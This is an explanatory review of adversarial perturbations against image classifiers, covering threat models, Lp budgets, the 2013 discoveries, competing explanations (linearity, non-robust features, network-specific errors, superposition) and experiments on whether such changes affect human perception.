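# Adversarial perturbations against image classifiers: gradient, targeted, black-box and one-pixel attacks

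## What an adversarial perturbation is and what the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes a trained classifier assign the wrong label, although a person would still give the image its original label. The classifier is a program that sorts images into classes, usually a neural network that has learned the task from labelled examples. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. The attacker alters only the input image, after training has ended; tampering with the training data is a separate subject, known as poisoning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on the input image as "evasion" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the vocabulary published by the US standards agency NIST.

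Some researchers study these changes with a real opponent in mind, such as someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a content filter. Others want to know how badly a system can fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one. They also give a scientific motive, which is that networks come close to human accuracy on ordinary photographs, yet a perturbation can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. This suggests that networks do not reach their decisions the way people do.

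### The classifier as a function

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in a grey image and three (red, green and blue) in a colour one. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1.

Most experiments use images from three collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in grey, at 28 by 28 pixels (784 values). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has much larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in the version that attack papers normally use. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out that ImageNet is so big that most attack papers use only part of it for testing. They also consider MNIST and CIFAR-10 too small and simple to be a demanding test of an attack or a defence.

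The classifier is a function f that takes the list of pixel values x and returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written z. A formula called softmax rescales them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three classes returns logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. Softmax turns them into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the top label is "cat". People call these outputs probabilities, and they have the right form, but a classifier with an output of 0.84 isn't necessarily right 84% of the time. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) notes that attacked networks assign high confidence to the wrong label.

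A loss measures how far the output is from a given label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that label's probability. In this example it is 0.17 for "cat" and 2.17 for "dog". Some attacks use a simpler loss, the score margin, which *Square Attack* (2019) defines as the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. With the logits above, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2. The predicted label changes when the margin falls below zero.

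The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes, so it has 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, one per pixel value. Training uses a similar list for the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

An image of 3,072 values can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is where the top label switches from one class to another, and an attack is a search for a short path across it.

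### Two ways to pose the problem

Write y for the correct label, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation, a list of changes as long as x. An attacker with a fixed budget ε (epsilon) looks for the strongest change that the budget allows:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range, so that the result is still an image. Alternatively, the attacker looks for the smallest change that succeeds:

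minimise size(δ), subject to x + δ having a wrong label and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the two kinds of perturbation "constrained" (fixed budget) and "optimized" (smallest change). For each image, the fixed-budget problem is whether an attack can succeed at a chosen ε, while the smallest-change problem is to find the minimum distance needed. An exact solution to the smallest-change problem would also answer the fixed-budget problem at every ε, since a budget is sufficient exactly when it is at least that distance.

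Exact solutions usually can't be found, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain, so practical attacks approximate them. A successful attack proves that an adversarial perturbation of that size exists, but an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial perturbations should be as small as possible. The smallest successful change barely crosses the decision boundary, and an attacker allowed a larger change would use all of it to make the wrong label more reliable. They are surely right when the aim is to judge security, but their argument assumes that the attacker's allowance, ε, is known. When it isn't, the smallest distance is useful because it can be measured without ε, and Biggio and Roli accept it as a measure of a classifier's sensitivity.

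Neither problem is complete until someone states which labels count as success, what the attacker can find out about the model and how to measure the perturbation's size. Security researchers call this statement a threat model. Success rates mean little without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, warns against comparing success rates directly across different threat models or objectives.

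### The goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. Yuan and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where an untargeted attacker wants to be taken for anyone else (dodging) and a targeted attacker wants to pass for a particular authorised user (impersonation). In the formulas, an untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label y, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the target label t.

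Targeted attacks are harder because fewer outcomes count as success. An attacker can build an untargeted attack from targeted ones by trying every wrong label and keeping the smallest perturbation. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. In older security literature, "targeted" often describes an attack on particular users or samples, so Biggio and Roli use "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead of "targeted" and "untargeted".

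A label can count as "wrong" either because it differs from the truth or because it differs from the label that the classifier gave the clean image. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, lists both definitions. The "fooling rate" of Akhtar and Mian uses the second. It is the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. Under the first definition, if a classifier is right on 80% of clean images, the easiest attack on the other 20% needs no change at all, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) observe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Many papers therefore attack only the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack.

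### The attacker's knowledge

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. One gradient calculation gives the direction in which to change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

An attacker without the model's weights may still be able to query it by submitting images and reading the outputs. In a score-based attack, the output includes scores or probabilities, so if a trial change lowers "cat" from 0.84 to 0.80, the attacker knows that it helped. In a label-only attack, which NIST calls "decision-based", the attacker sees only the predicted label. The label stays "cat" until the image crosses the decision boundary, so the attacker can't tell before then whether the search is getting closer.

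An attacker who cannot query the model can still try a transfer attack, computing a perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hoping that it also fools the target. Vassilev and colleagues call mixed cases grey-box, for instance when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and someone who knows that it sorts animals can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on.

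Researchers test defences against white-box attackers, although Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks, which require no inside knowledge, as the most practical. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. A defence that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, but one that withstands less informed attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

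### The budget

Researchers usually measure a perturbation with one of three Lp norms, and its size depends on which one they use.

- L0 is the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values differs; some other work counts each value separately.
- L2 is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values.
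- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. One attacker shifts every value up or down by 8/255, while another changes only one pixel, shifting each of its three colour values by 123/255. The first perturbation has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, and the second has an L2 length of √3 × 123/255.

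| Measure | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One pixel shifted by 123/255 in three colours |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 1,024 | 1 |
| L2 (length) | 1.74 | 0.84 |
| L-infinity (largest change) | 0.031 | 0.48 |

By L-infinity, the whole-image shift is about fifteen times smaller than the single-pixel change. By L2 it is twice as large, and by L0 it is the maximum possible, because it changes every pixel. Whether a perturbation is small therefore depends on the measure. The whole-image shift is within an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but exceeds an L2 budget of 1.5, and the single-pixel change is within only the L2 budget.

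The choice of norm also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to resist changes of L2 length up to 1.5, and an attacker who beats it with changes below 0.1 in L-infinity. The result is useful but does not disprove the claim, because such changes can exceed the L2 limit. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, for example, gives an L2 length of about 5.5.

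These measures approximate the human judgement that a picture still shows the same thing, but Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them captures human perception perfectly. Real attackers also need not stay within limits set by these measures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call this approach "highly limited" but defend it because its precision lets researchers refute one another's claims, and because a classifier that fails against such restricted changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. The second reason does not imply that a classifier is safe if it does well under a norm budget, and they do not claim that it does.

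### The discovery in 2013

Spammers were fooling classifiers long before anyone perturbed an image. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed from 2004 onwards that a few well-chosen words could get an email past a linear spam filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Many then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested one on malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity.

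Biggio, Roli and others suspected that the attack had been too weak, and worked with Šrndić and Laskov to build a better one that follows the gradient. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 paper posted online in 2017, poses the fixed-budget problem, which is to push the classifier's score as far as possible towards "legitimate" without exceeding a maximum distance. On MNIST, the attack made a linear classifier read a "3" as a "7", with at most 5,000 grey levels of change summed over the 784 pixels. The final image only weakly resembled a 7. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, 5 to 10 additions almost always got malware past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but largely because their gradients were close to zero for most of the malicious files, which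 left the search with no direction to follow. Adding a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files allowed it to progress.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. The changes they found were almost invisible. They made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with a typical change per pixel value of 0.0065, less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

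For one small MNIST network, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel, or about 1.8 in L2 length, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, more than four times as strong, caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

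## Why a small change to the pixels can change the label

A weak adversarial perturbation causes far more errors than much stronger random noise, so the direction of a change matters more than its size. An explanation has to show why a tiny change in some direction alters the classifier's scores so much, and why training leaves the classifier sensitive to that direction.

### Many small changes add up

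Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a small change to the pixels can change the label because deep networks are too linear. Early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Take a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the n pixel values. If w is the list of weights, a perturbation δ changes the score like this:

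w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

To raise the score as far as possible under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term in w·δ is then positive, and if the weights have an average size of m, the terms add up to

shift = ε × m × n

The shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even when the budget stays the same. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.02, the score moves by about 1.9 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and by about 94 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). A shift of 94 would far exceed the lead of 2 that "cat" had over "dog" in the earlier example. This comparison assumes that the weights are the same size for both images. If they shrank with the square root of n, as in common recipes for a network's starting weights, the shift for the larger image would be about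 13.

Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If each value moves up or down by ε at random and the weights are of similar size, the total effect is typically around ε × m × √n. For the CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.035, about 1/55 of the effect of the deliberate change.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although the perturbation did not look like the difference between a 3 and a 7. Deep networks aren't linear overall, but designers build them from parts that behave linearly over much of their range to make them easier to train. Near a given image, an attacker can therefore use the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that does this, made one MNIST network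 misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images.

That success shows that a linear approximation is good enough for an attack, but not that linearity is the cause of the vulnerability. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object that some perturbations work where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Single-pixel changes also challenge the linear explanation, because their effect cannot come from adding up small changes across thousands of pixels.

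A large n isn't enough either, because the clean image's score is also a sum over n values. Suppose a linear classifier with equal weights separates all-white images from all-black ones. Its clean score and the shift an attacker can cause both grow in proportion to n, so larger images are no easier to attack. The argument works only if the correct class's lead is small compared with the total size of the weights.

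### The distance to the decision boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turn this comparison into a distance. Let c be the class that a linear classifier currently chooses and k another class, with scores z and weights w. A perturbation δ changes the lead of c over k by (w_c − w_k)·δ. For a given L2 length, it reduces the lead most when it points directly against w_c − w_k, and the reduction is then the product of the two lengths. The lead reaches zero when

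length of δ = (z_c − z_k) / (length of w_c − w_k)

The nearest boundary is with the class that has the smallest ratio, which may not be the class with the second-highest score. When size is measured in the L-infinity norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is again m × n.

Suppose the lead is 2 and every weight difference is 0.02 in size. With 3,072 values, the boundary is 1.8 away in L2 and about 8.3/255 away in L-infinity. With 150,528 values, the L2 distance falls to 0.26 and the L-infinity distance falls to about a sixth of one brightness step (1/255).

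Typical images lie close to a boundary because training rewards a large lead in score for the correct label, not a large distance from the boundary. With only two classes, a lead of 5 already gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the loss has little further to fall. Training can build that lead from thousands of small weights, each of which brings the boundary closer for a given lead. Only the mild penalty on large weights in many training recipes discourages this. For an image with n pixel values, the boundary is typically about √n times as far away in a random direction as in the nearest one, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

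For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced the weights with gradients and repeated the calculation until the label changed. The perturbations averaged 20% of the image's L2 length for a small MNIST network, 2.3% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. These are upper estimates of the smallest change needed, since the method may miss the nearest boundary. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that L-infinity changes below 0.1 were enough to change the label of over 90% of MNIST test images on a well-trained network.

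Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that a small change can change the label because the region of images a network assigns to each class extends in almost every direction, and so passes close to almost every image. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10.

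Their account predicts that more robust networks have regions with fewer dimensions that lie further from random images. Both patterns held across 18 networks, although even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions. The two measurements are partly dependent, because when a region lies close to every starting point, the search stops early and the samples keep most of the variety of the starting noise. The correlation also doesn't show whether the high dimension causes the vulnerability or is another symptom of it.

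### Predictive features that people do not use

None of this explains why training would choose directions that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues propose that it does so because those directions help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

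average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image, and non-robust otherwise. Training for accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds.

To test the idea, they altered the CIFAR-10 training images in two ways. The first version was meant to keep only robust features. They used an adversarially trained network, which learns from perturbed images that are recomputed throughout training. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, what remained of it did not help predict the label. As a control, they built a similar set using an ordinary network.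 They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training.

| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
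| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network far more robust, so the data must be part of the cause. However, when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they got a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

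The second version was designed so that only non-robust features would predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, and then relabelled it as that class. In one variant the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". To a person, both training sets look mislabelled throughout.

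New networks trained on these images still did well on ordinary test images with correct labels. They scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, they scored 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence, despite its lower score. A network that had learned only from visible shapes would call real cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. To do better than chance, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of deer.

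When the targets are random, the perturbations might also carry faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-target set. Robust features can therefore explain part of the random-target result but not the fixed-target result.

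*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about non-robust features to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that these features can mislead ordinary networks even on unmodified photographs, and that robust networks classify some of those photographs better. It also describes a 2023 critique, according to which non-robust features are useful only in training with labels.

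### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations exploit errors in a single network. He searched for changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the correct label. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from a standard gradient attack fooled a new network 52.1% of the time.

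He then repeated the fixed-target experiment. Networks trained on images from the standard attack reached 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Those trained on images with his own perturbations reached 2.5%, so they had learned almost nothing about the real classes.

Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argues, contain no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are flipped. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then altered its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so overfitting to the wrong labels had caused the weakness.

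In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such errors exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the errors will not end the problem as long as classifiers also rely on useful but fragile features. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks and that networks learn nothing useful from them, which is what they would expect if transfer depends on shared features. They successfully defend the existence of non-robust features but do not settle how many ordinary attacks rely on them.

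Crawford and colleagues developed a way to estimate whether a perturbation exploits an error peculiar to the attacked network or alters features that retrained copies of it also use. They retrained the network four times from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output on the clean and the perturbed image. An output that hardly changes indicates an error, while one that changes as much as it would between real images of the two classes indicates altered features. On CIFAR-10, many successful perturbations exploited errors when the size limit was small, while most altered shared features when the limit was larger.

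Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes divided the images in a similar way. After these changes, 95% of images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label, but 86% of those designed not to transfer went back to the correct label. The method assumes that retrained copies learn the same features, so it would count a useful feature that only one network learned as an error.

### Many features in the same neurons

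A newer explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. In this work, a "feature" is a direction in the activity of a layer that stands for some property of the image. A layer with d neurons has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length one, reading off feature j gives

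aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly and choose ones whose effects add up, just as small pixel changes add up in the linear argument. For example, fifty features, each with a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1 with the target feature, together add 0.5 to the target's activation.

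Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed more of them into the 20 neurons and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

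The researchers could not directly change superposition in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they could only compare versions of differing robustness. A second network, trained to break a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed that activity more accurately for the robust versions. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation from the overlaps in small linear networks. The perturbations found by a gradient attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They then trained larger image networks, with a narrow layer before the output, on CIFAR-10. When that layer had two neurons for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted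 how an attack would affect the classes that were neither its source nor its target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten neurons, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-neuron network, where the theory worked best, classified only 59% of clean images correctly, so few people would use it.

### Tests that separate the explanations

These explanations are partly compatible, but they predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time. Stevinson and colleagues found a counterexample to the idea that linearity and a large number of inputs are enough to make a network vulnerable. When they gave their small linear network as many neurons as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The network was still linear, so the overlap between directions made the difference in this setting.

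The relabelling experiment distinguishes useful features from errors, because a new network can learn to classify real images from the perturbations only if they contain useful features. Retraining on the same data is another test, since a new network should learn the same features but not make the same errors.

It is harder to separate the superposition explanation from the non-robust features explanation. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature is fragile because of the pattern it detects in the images. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. A decisive test would change how a full-sized network stores features while keeping the data fixed, but so far researchers have done this mainly in small or deliberately narrowed networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that Stevinson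 and colleagues' evidence from deep networks consists of correlations with overlaps in the final layer, not with features recovered from earlier layers.

The superposition explanation predicts that adversarial training should always reduce superposition, which researchers can check indirectly in larger networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this in networks ranging from a single layer to ResNet-18. As capacity grew, the effect of adversarial training shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it. This counts against the view that a network must store fewer features to become robust. How features overlap may matter more than how much they overlap. Gorton and Lewis suspected this when some of their small networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

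## When a change is imperceptible to people

Researchers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible, and they usually check this with a norm, which measures the size of the change in pixel values. Whether a person notices the change also depends on where it is in the image, how it compares with its surroundings, how large the image is on the screen and how long the person looks.

"Imperceptible" may mean that people can't tell the changed image from the original even when they see the two side by side, or only that they suspect nothing when they see the changed image alone. An adversarial perturbation doesn't have to be imperceptible in either sense, because a person can notice something odd and still label the image correctly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding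 that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition.

### Where the usual budgets come from

The usual L-infinity budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's early argument for this norm was based on digital devices rather than eyesight. They argued that a device that rounds brightness to whole steps cannot register changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

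The best-known early example, an image of a panda that a network relabelled "gibbon", fits the rounding argument. According to Elsayed and colleagues, its perturbation was smaller than 1/255, too small to save in an 8-bit file. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight pixel levels, so the rounding argument does not apply to it. That budget became standard on CIFAR-10 after Aleksander Madry and colleagues used it for adversarial training in 2017, and 4/255 later became standard in ImageNet benchmarks. Neither number seems to come from a test of human vision.

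*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 attack papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of these did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

The budgets are also hard to compare across image sizes. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 4/255 gives an L2 change of 6.1, which is three and a half times the change of 1.74 from shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

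### Equal norms, different pictures

A norm is not a good substitute for visibility. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show that two images can look alike despite a large distance between them, or look different despite a small one. For example, slightly shifting and rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse made a network call it a truck. The picture still looks like the same horse, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values changed, and its L2 distance from the original is at least 15.83.

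To test the other direction, the researchers recruited 399 people in the United States to label 25 images each, using ten possible labels. Some participants saw unaltered images, others saw images perturbed to fool only a network, and a separate group saw images perturbed by a similar amount to mislead people as well. For MNIST, a team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used gradient attacks steered towards images that kept little of the original's visual structure.

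| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Accuracy of people, unaltered images | Images made to fool a network | Images made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5–4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People were almost as confident about the edited digits as about the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). The editor had in effect turned one digit into another, so a network that changed its answer was arguably correct. Confidence dropped to about 3 for the misleading CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that people had trouble making them out.

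The L-infinity change of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is more than three times the 8/255 that is now usual, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their experiment is good evidence that a norm does not measure what people see, but it does not show that changes within 8/255 can mislead people.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a pair of unedited MNIST digits from different classes that differ in only 63 of their 784 pixels. Measured by L0 and L2, a digit can be closer to one from another class than to a noisy copy of itself. L-infinity separates this pair better, since the distance between the two digits is 1.0, the largest possible.

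### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images instead of separate pixels. For each pair of matching windows, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average brightness, σ₁² and σ₂² the variance (a measure of contrast), and σ₁₂ the covariance, which is high when both windows are bright and dark in the same places:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

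The constants c and d prevent division by numbers close to zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

In a window with an average brightness of 0.5, raising every value by 8/255 keeps the pattern the same and gives an SSIM of 0.998. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, SSIM is about 0.63 in a nearly smooth window (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.99 in a strongly textured one (0.2). All three changes have the same L2 and L-infinity sizes, but random noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues also found that changes of the same L2 size can affect people differently. At an L2 distance of 6, people labelled 89% of images correctly when the attack started from an image with high SSIM, and 57% when it started from one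 with low SSIM.

SSIM fails when an object moves, because it compares each window with whatever now occupies the same place. The horse image misclassified as a "truck" had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. SSIM can also give high scores to images of different subjects. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 for pictures of two different animals and 0.95 for a portrait before and after they swapped in another person's face. Adding noise to the same two originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87, although the subjects had not changed.

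LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares how several layers of a trained image network respond to the two pictures. It rescales the responses and takes a weighted sum of their squared differences. Its developers chose the weights to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A low score means the images are similar. Because the layers respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, LPIPS can register differences that matter to people but have little effect on pixel distances.

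LPIPS has a weakness because it relies on a neural network. A perturbation can greatly change the network's responses without visibly changing the picture, and an attacker who knows that LPIPS is the test can search for visible changes that barely affect the score. The problem predates LPIPS. Sharif and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found adversarial examples disappointing partly because vision researchers were already using distances between network features as approximate perceptual distances.

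Combining measures does not necessarily help. If two measures both reject a harmless rotation, requiring an image to pass both will still reject it, and if both accept a misleading image, requiring it to pass only one will still accept it. Sharif and colleagues therefore recommend experiments with people alongside any automatic score.

### Viewers given a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect people who have little time to look. Their 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen that showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns to interrupt further visual processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

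The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that imitates the blur towards the edge of human vision. They used an L-infinity size of 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They wanted a change that people could notice, but anyone with time to look would still give the image the same label.

Such a strong perturbation might cause mistakes just by degrading the image. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but breaks its match with the image. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the predictions of two networks that weren't used to make them. People were also more accurate with the flipped perturbations than with the matching ones, including 22 of 35 participants in the cat and dog task, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of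 32 with vegetables.

Another test offered only wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". In all three tasks, people chose the attacker's class more often than chance, which a general loss of image quality would not explain.

The effect was modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data, with an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. They also ran the cat and dog task without a time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% with the matching perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, so part of the original effect may have come from the perturbation covering important details of the animal.

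### Small perturbations and unlimited time

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. Across three experiments, 1,174 participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class. In the most informative design, an attack had pushed one version towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted version would do no better than chance across the two tasks.

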